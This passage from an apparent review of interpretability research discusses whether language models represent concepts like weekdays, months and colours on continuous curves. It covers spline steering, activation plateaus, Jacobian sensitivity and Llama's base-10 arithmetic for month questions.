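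Oozeer and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unequal, but they did not test straight-line steering in the full space. When they trained encoders on the 64 components, the results were indistinguishable from straight-line steering in all 22 cases they tested. The gain may therefore come from replacing the whole activation rather than from following a curve.

One of their checks leaves the same doubt. For weekdays, they also computed the exact pullback metric, and its paths differed from the encoder's by only 0.2% of the distance between the end points. They conclude that the encoder is a faithful substitute for the exact metric. But both searches started from the straight line, so their paths would also agree if neither had moved far from it.

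The results for ages are as expected from the Fisher–Rao example. A metric that matches Hellinger distance between outputs makes the direct route short, and the path reached only 14% of the ages in between.

Their rerun of the spline also casts some doubt on its original advantage over the straight line. With both methods confined to 64 components, the spline departed from natural outputs about as much as the straight line did. This is not a clean failure to replicate, because in the weekday task neither method made the target likely, whereas Wurgaft and colleagues had moved the probability steadily to it. The chat model and the varied wording of the questions may explain the difference.

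### Knowing the shape in advance

A limitation of the spline is that a researcher must already know the concept's values, their order and whether they form a loop. Wurgaft and colleagues recovered the order of weekdays and months from the activations, but they still needed the correct answer to every question and decided themselves to make the curve a loop. They acknowledge this limitation and list a method without such labels as future work.

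Intermediate values are easier to supply for images. In *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Butt, Skierś and colleagues (2026) prompted an image generator for five levels of each attribute, such as straight, slightly wavy, wavy, curly and coily hair. Someone still had to name and order the levels. The researchers then fitted a curve with a single coordinate to the activations. The curve scored 28.6 on a standard measure of how far steered images differ from reference images, compared with 47.9 for a linear direction fitted to the same levels (lower is better).

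The other two methods have weaker requirements. Oozeer and colleagues' method doesn't require labelled prompts or a decision about whether the curve is a loop, but it does require a list of the concept's tokens. Such a list exists for weekdays because the answer is itself a weekday, but a sycophantic reply contains no token for how sycophantic it is. Curveball steering requires two labelled groups and no order, but researchers cannot name the positions between those groups.

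The shape can sometimes be found without labels. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* recovers known curves by looking at which dictionary vectors are active together, and *Beyond Linear Concepts* (2026) clusters activations, then uses a language model to name the clusters. Raval and colleagues point out that steering also needs a mapping that works on new activations and runs backwards, from a position on the shape to an activation. They rejected UMAP, a popular tool for plotting high-dimensional data that *Beyond Linear Concepts* uses, because placing a new point means repeating the whole optimisation, which can change the map.

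## Whether the model uses the curve and the points between known values

A closed spline through seven weekday averages has infinitely many points, but only seven come from activations. The researcher's choice of curve determines the rest. Two papers from 2026 examine whether those other points are meaningful to a language model, and whether the model uses the circle in its calculations at all.

### Arrangement, continuity and use

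A reader might draw three different claims from a plot of the weekday circle. The first, arrangement, is that the activations for the seven days lie on a circle in calendar order. The second, continuity, is that a point between two days represents something in between, such as late on Monday. The third, use, is that the model finds its answers by moving around the circle.

Evidence that activations lie on a curve does not show that the model uses the curve or the points between known values. GPT-2 arranges the weekdays in a circle but cannot do weekday arithmetic, and word statistics alone can put the months in a ring. A model can also use a circle without using the points between known values. Small networks trained on modular addition, for example, add angles but never receive a number between 3 and 4.

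Engels and colleagues had some evidence that the circle of days is continuous and that the model uses it. The phrase "very late on Monday" shifted an activation towards Tuesday, and moving an activation to another day's place on the circle changed the model's answer. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim) re-examines the evidence for continuity, and *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) the evidence for use.

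### Steering at layer 2

Gupta and colleagues fitted the same kind of spline as Wurgaft and colleagues, but steered Llama 3.1 8B at layer 2 instead of layer 28, and at the token for the day itself. Most of their prompts were ordinary sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train." The answer to an arithmetic question has to be a weekday, which could force a discrete response. Weekday tokens had 74% of the probability at the answer position in the arithmetic questions, and 2% at the end of the ordinary sentences.

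To move a prompt about day $s$ to position $u$ on the spline $\sigma$, they replaced its activation $a$ with

$$x = a + \sigma(u) - c_s,$$

where $c_s$ is the average activation for day $s$. This keeps everything in $a$ that does not depend on the day. They then moved $u$ around the ring in equal steps and measured the output at the end of the sentence. The output barely changed near each day and changed quickly between days, like a staircase with seven steps. Steering at layer 28 gave a smoother response.

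They also measured how sensitive the layer 28 activation is to small changes at layer 2. If $J$ is the Jacobian between the two, its Frobenius norm

$$\|J\|_F = \sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(J^\top J)}$$

summarises the effect of small steps in all directions at once. Across a grid of points on, inside and outside the ring, this norm had seven minima, one at each day. The regions of low sensitivity extended outwards from the days like spokes.

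The size of the contrast depends heavily on the direction of the step. The table gives the sensitivity between the days divided by the sensitivity at the days.

| Direction of the small step | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the ring | 3.71 | 6.68 | 1.34 |
| Towards or away from the centre | 1.14 | 1.39 | 0.98 |
| Random, perpendicular to the space of the ring | 1.09 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
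| All directions (Frobenius norm) | 1.12 | 1.30 | 1.01 |

The staircase along the ring is pronounced in Llama and Mistral. Overall sensitivity drops modestly at the days in those two models and hardly at all in GPT-2 XL.

Weekday words explain part of the pattern. When Gupta and colleagues removed the 14 weekday tokens from the output distribution, the changes became much smaller, but the seven peaks between the days remained. The tokens whose scores followed the sevenfold pattern most closely had nothing to do with weekdays.

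### Activation plateaus

Gupta and colleagues treat low sensitivity as a sign that an activation resembles those the model normally produces. This idea comes from earlier work on activation plateaus, which are regions of activation space where small changes hardly affect the output.

In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) took pairs of prompts that differed in their last token. They recorded the activation at that token after the first layer, moved it in a straight line from one prompt's value to the other's, and measured how far the activation after the last layer moved. Between "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in", the last-layer activation stayed nearly constant, jumped, and then stayed nearly constant again. Between "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", it changed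 at a roughly even rate.

Networks with random weights showed no such jumps. The jumps became sharper as training went on, and larger models had sharper ones.

The steps also become sharper when more layers lie between the change and the measurement. In a toy example, suppose an activation is a fraction $x$ of the way from one prompt to another, and each layer turns $x$ into $3x^2 - 2x^3$. This leaves 0, 0.5 and 1 unchanged and moves every other value towards the nearer end. An activation a quarter of the way along moves to 0.16 after one layer, 0.07 after two and 0.01 after three. Steering at layer 2 can therefore produce steps even if steering at layer 28, with few layers left, produces a smooth change.

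Plateaus may surround familiar activations because they reduce the effect of noise from features that share dimensions. Such features add small unwanted amounts to each other, and on a plateau these small deviations change little. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024), Giglemiani and colleagues built artificial activations from a sparse autoencoder's dictionary vectors and found that they lacked the plateaus seen around real activations.

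A more specific test came from Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*. If a network corrects errors of this kind, it should respond more readily to a push along one feature's direction than to a push along a mixture of two. They pushed layer 2 activations in six models along pairs of candidate features, such as wealth and gender, and along mixtures of each pair. If $x$ and $y$ are the two parts of a push, each divided by the amount that leaves the plateau on its own, the edge of the plateau roughly followed

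$$x^p + y^p = 1.$$

With $p = 2$, a mixture of two directions leaves the plateau at the same size as either direction alone. The median $p$ was 2.30 for the candidate features and 2.02 for differences between randomly paired activations. At 2.30, an even mixture has to be about 5% larger than a single feature to leave the plateau, so the effect is real but small. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim expect a larger $p$ for the model's true features, which their candidates only approximate.

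Gupta and colleagues also say that plateaus could instead come from a general robustness that training produces, or from later layers returning activations to the manifold where they usually lie. They accept that the cause is unknown and that low sensitivity may not reliably identify familiar activations.

If later layers return activations to a manifold, the effect of a step depends on its direction. Steps off the curve should fade, but steps along a continuous curve should survive because they change the value it represents. Sensitivity along such a curve should then be fairly steady rather than low. The staircase in Llama and Mistral shows that these models respond to a point near Monday much as they respond to Monday, which is good evidence against continuity whatever causes plateaus. The small differences in the other directions add little evidence.

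### Looking for something between the days

High sensitivity at points between two days would matter less if some ordinary input produced activations there. Gupta and colleagues looked for such inputs by trying clock time, uncertainty and a large sample of web text.

The clock-time experiment used sentences that named an hour and then a day. If the weekday circle represented time continuously, the hours of one day would cover about 51 degrees. The largest shift found was 6.3 degrees, and 99.8% of the variation between hours lay outside the plane of the circle. The experiment reproduced the shifts that Engels and colleagues had reported, but phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size.

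They then steered prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", where the model has to predict an hour. Moving the activation halfway to the next or previous day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. A step of the same length off the ring, in the direction that separates "late" from "early", moved the prediction 1.1 hours later or 1.8 hours earlier. So Llama does represent the time of day, but in a different direction from the ring.

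To test uncertainty, they wrote sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves" and varied the balance between the two days. As the balance became more even, the activations moved inwards along one day's spoke, not along the arc. When the other day became more likely, most of them lay on that day's spoke. With an even balance, they were 21–27% closer to the centre than when the sentence was certain.

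This is a sensible way to represent uncertainty on a circle, because the average of Monday and Wednesday points towards Tuesday, and a model that mixed the two days would represent "Monday or Wednesday" as a weak Tuesday. The evidence is less clear for neighbouring days, whose clusters were too close together to separate cleanly when Gupta and colleagues repeated the test with five other kinds of wording.

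The web text consisted of 32,799 excerpts, each ending in the name of a day. At first the activations seemed to fill the gaps between days, because those for a single day were spread out by 0.65 of the ring's radius and neighbouring days were only 0.90 apart. Gupta and colleagues then replaced the last word of each excerpt with each of the other six days and subtracted the average of the seven versions. This reduced the spread to 0.23 and left seven separate clusters, because the preceding text had mostly shifted all seven days together.

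This test only covers text up to and including the name of a day. The activation at "Monday" in "Monday evening" cannot reflect the word "evening", and the sample did not include expressions such as "the weekend" or "the night before the match". The test found no weekday names in context on the arcs, but other phrases might land there. Gupta and colleagues also stress that weekdays may be especially likely to look discrete because they are a discrete concept, and that other interpolation methods might give different curves.

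### Equal lengths and unequal effects

Steps of equal length along a fitted curve can have unequal effects in the model. In Llama, a short step along the ring between two days moves the layer 28 activation 3.71 times as far as an equal step at a day. If the remaining layers passed on both changes in the same proportion, the KL divergence would be about 14 times as large for the step between days, because KL divergence grows with the square of the change when the change is small.

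Suppose the sensitivity follows a cosine wave, rising from 1 at Monday to 3.71 halfway to Tuesday, then falling back to 1 at Tuesday. The middle half of the arc then produces 68% of the change at layer 28. A path with evenly spaced points would put half of them in the outer quarters, near the two days, which produce only 32% of the change. Spacing the points by their effect on the output would make the steps more even, but it would not give the points between the days a meaning.

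Distances between whole days are less affected. Each arc between neighboring days contains one jump, so moving from Monday to Thursday still crosses three jumps. If the model distinguishes only the seven days, counting days is as informative as measuring distance along the curve.

The density-based metric and the pullback metric agree more here than they did in the network with the circular road. Both make the arcs between the days long, and only the plain length of the spline does not. The density-based metric does so because activations are rare there, and the pullback metric does so because the output changes quickly there.

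### Llama adds months in base 10

Feucht and colleagues studied how Llama 3.1 8B answers questions such as "What month is six months after August?" One natural method is to start at August on the circle of months and turn half a circle to February. Another is to treat August as 8, add 6 to get 14, a number the first method never produces, and then work out that the fourteenth month is February.

To find where the calculation happens, they searched for small subspaces of the activation at the last token that carry one piece of information, such as the starting month. If the columns of $R$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace, a swap replaces only that part of the original activation $h_o$ with the same part from another prompt, $h_c$:

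$$h = h_o + RR^\top(h_c - h_o).$$

Training adjusts $R$ until the swap changes the answer as it should. For example, swapping in the starting month from a question about October should turn "two months after April" into "two months after October". Just before the MLP in layer 18, swaps of either the starting value or the number to add worked in at least 93% of cases, in questions about months, weekdays and hours. After that MLP, the two inputs could no longer be separated this way, and the answer had its own subspace.

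Feucht and colleagues then showed what layer 18 computes by swapping the relevant part of the activation between different kinds of question. When they moved it from "6+8=" into a question about months, Llama tended to answer February. When they moved it from "six months after August" into a sum, Llama tended to answer 14. In over 60% of the swaps into sums, Llama gave the expected sum or that sum plus 100, and it never gave a month. Month questions with the same answer but different sums, such as 3 and 15 for March, also produced different numbers. A circle with twelve positions could not represent this difference, because 3 and 15 fall at the same position.

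Llama answers questions about months, weekdays and hours by adding with the circles it uses for ordinary numbers. Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes on plain sums to predict sines and cosines with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Changing the activation along these probes' directions also changed the answers to the questions about months, weekdays and hours. The steering was ten times the natural size and still failed on some prompts, so later layers probably use other directions too.

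In Llama's layer 18 MLP, 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the total, do most of the adding. Switching them off reduced accuracy on plain sums from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the others in that MLP left it at 86%. The neurons form groups that each handle one period. Two of the neurons respond to whether the sum is odd or even, and without them Llama gives more probability to the numbers next to the right answer.

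Llama's mistakes also fit this account. The table lists its accuracy by the size of the sum before conversion to a month, day or hour.

| | Within the first cycle | Second cycle | Third cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 100% | 68% | 31% |
| Weekdays | 95% | 88% | 25% |
| Hours | 100% | 81% | 18% |

A model that worked out months by rotating around a circle would have no reason to do worse after passing December. But these errors alone are weak evidence, much less convincing than the swaps, because Llama 3 8B, a close relative, got almost every month question right in Engels and colleagues' tests, including those that run past December.

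The results are least consistent for weekdays. In the swaps between tasks, Llama behaved as if Monday were 5, but probe steering worked best with Saturday as 0, which makes Monday 2. Feucht and colleagues say they do not understand how Llama numbers the days, although they are confident it uses the same neurons. They studied only one model and only addition questions.

Feucht and colleagues still found the weekday circle throughout the network at the token for the starting day, so it can give later layers the day named in the question. Moving an activation around the circle then changes the number that Llama adds, which explains why the interventions by Engels and colleagues worked. At the last token, a circle for the answer appears reliably only in layers 22–25, well after layer 18. How Llama gets from 14 to February is still unknown, and this second circle could be involved.

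### Evidence from continuous quantities

These results are consistent with the smooth steering that Wurgaft and colleagues reported. On the same arithmetic questions, Gupta and colleagues found that the model's output changed in steps when they moved the day's activation at layer 2, but smoothly when they moved the answer's activation at layer 28. A spline through late-layer activations is still useful for shifting an answer gradually from Monday to Thursday. But the smooth change is weak evidence that the model represents anything between the days, because a late activation can blend the scores of two answers without representing a value between them.

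Other features are better candidates for continuity than weekdays because they have many more values, and for some, real inputs exist between any two values. Sarfati and colleagues found that moving along a curve in Llama 3.2 1B shifted the estimated mean of a list of numbers while keeping its spread steady. Gurnee and colleagues changed where Claude breaks a line by editing its representation of the character count.

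Modell steered Llama 2 7B towards chosen release years. Except for targets in the 1950s, the model remained about as likely to answer with a year, so the steering did not simply break it. But the steering steps were much larger than the estimated curve, and Modell did not test whether small, equal steps along the curve had equal effects.

Some graded quantities may not need a curve. Zhou (2026), in *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, studied verb bias, a verb's tendency to appear with one sentence structure rather than another. "Give", for example, fits both "gave her a book" and "gave a book to her". Zhou found a low-dimensional direction for this tendency in steering vectors, and editing the vectors towards other values systematically shifted which structure the model preferred. This supports the view that models use graded values, but it isn't evidence for or against movement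 along a curved manifold.

### Testing the two views on colour

Colour would be a fairer test of continuity than weekdays, because an image can show any shade between blue and green. In *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026) computed average activations for 100 hues in three models that process both images and text. The averages formed a closed curve, with the hues that people call green bunched together.

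The spacing on this curve seems to matter for behaviour. When the models had to pick the most similar colour, their confidence correlated more strongly with the cosine similarity between hues (0.78–0.84) than with the difference in hue (0.60–0.66). Savietto and colleagues also made the models report a different colour from the one in a photograph. The best method overall succeeded in 85–96% of attempts, but they tried only six named colours. No one has shown that steering to a point between blue and green makes a model report turquoise.

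An experiment could fit the curve to half of the hues, steer to the other half at an early layer, and compare the results with the model's responses to real images of those hues. If steering and real images both produce smooth changes, the model treats the curve as continuous. If both produce steps, the model sorts colours into categories, and the curve describes it correctly. If real images produce smooth changes but steering produces steps, the curve misses the model's activations between the fitted hues. Weekdays do not allow this comparison because no real inputs are known to lie between Monday and Tuesday.

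Researchers could ask the model which of two patches is closer to the colour of an object. The question should not ask for a colour word, because a choice between "blue" and "green" could itself create a jump. To test use of the curve as well as continuity, they could edit the hue of one patch and check whether the judgement changes by the right amount. Because the greens are bunched together, the steps should be equal in hue, not in distance along the curve.

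Text-only models are less suitable for testing continuity in colour. *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo, 2026) compared activations for colour descriptions with a standard colour space in which distances approximate the differences people see. The match was weak, between 0 and 0.2 on a scale where 1 is perfect. It peaked in early to middle layers, then collapsed towards the output, so failing to find continuity in a late layer of such a model would prove little.

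Points between known values are easier to test when the values are numbers. Sarfati and colleagues chose means that were 50 apart, but a list can also have a mean in between, such as 325. Researchers could check whether that list's activation falls on the curve fitted to the other means, and whether steering to that point gives the same output as the real list.
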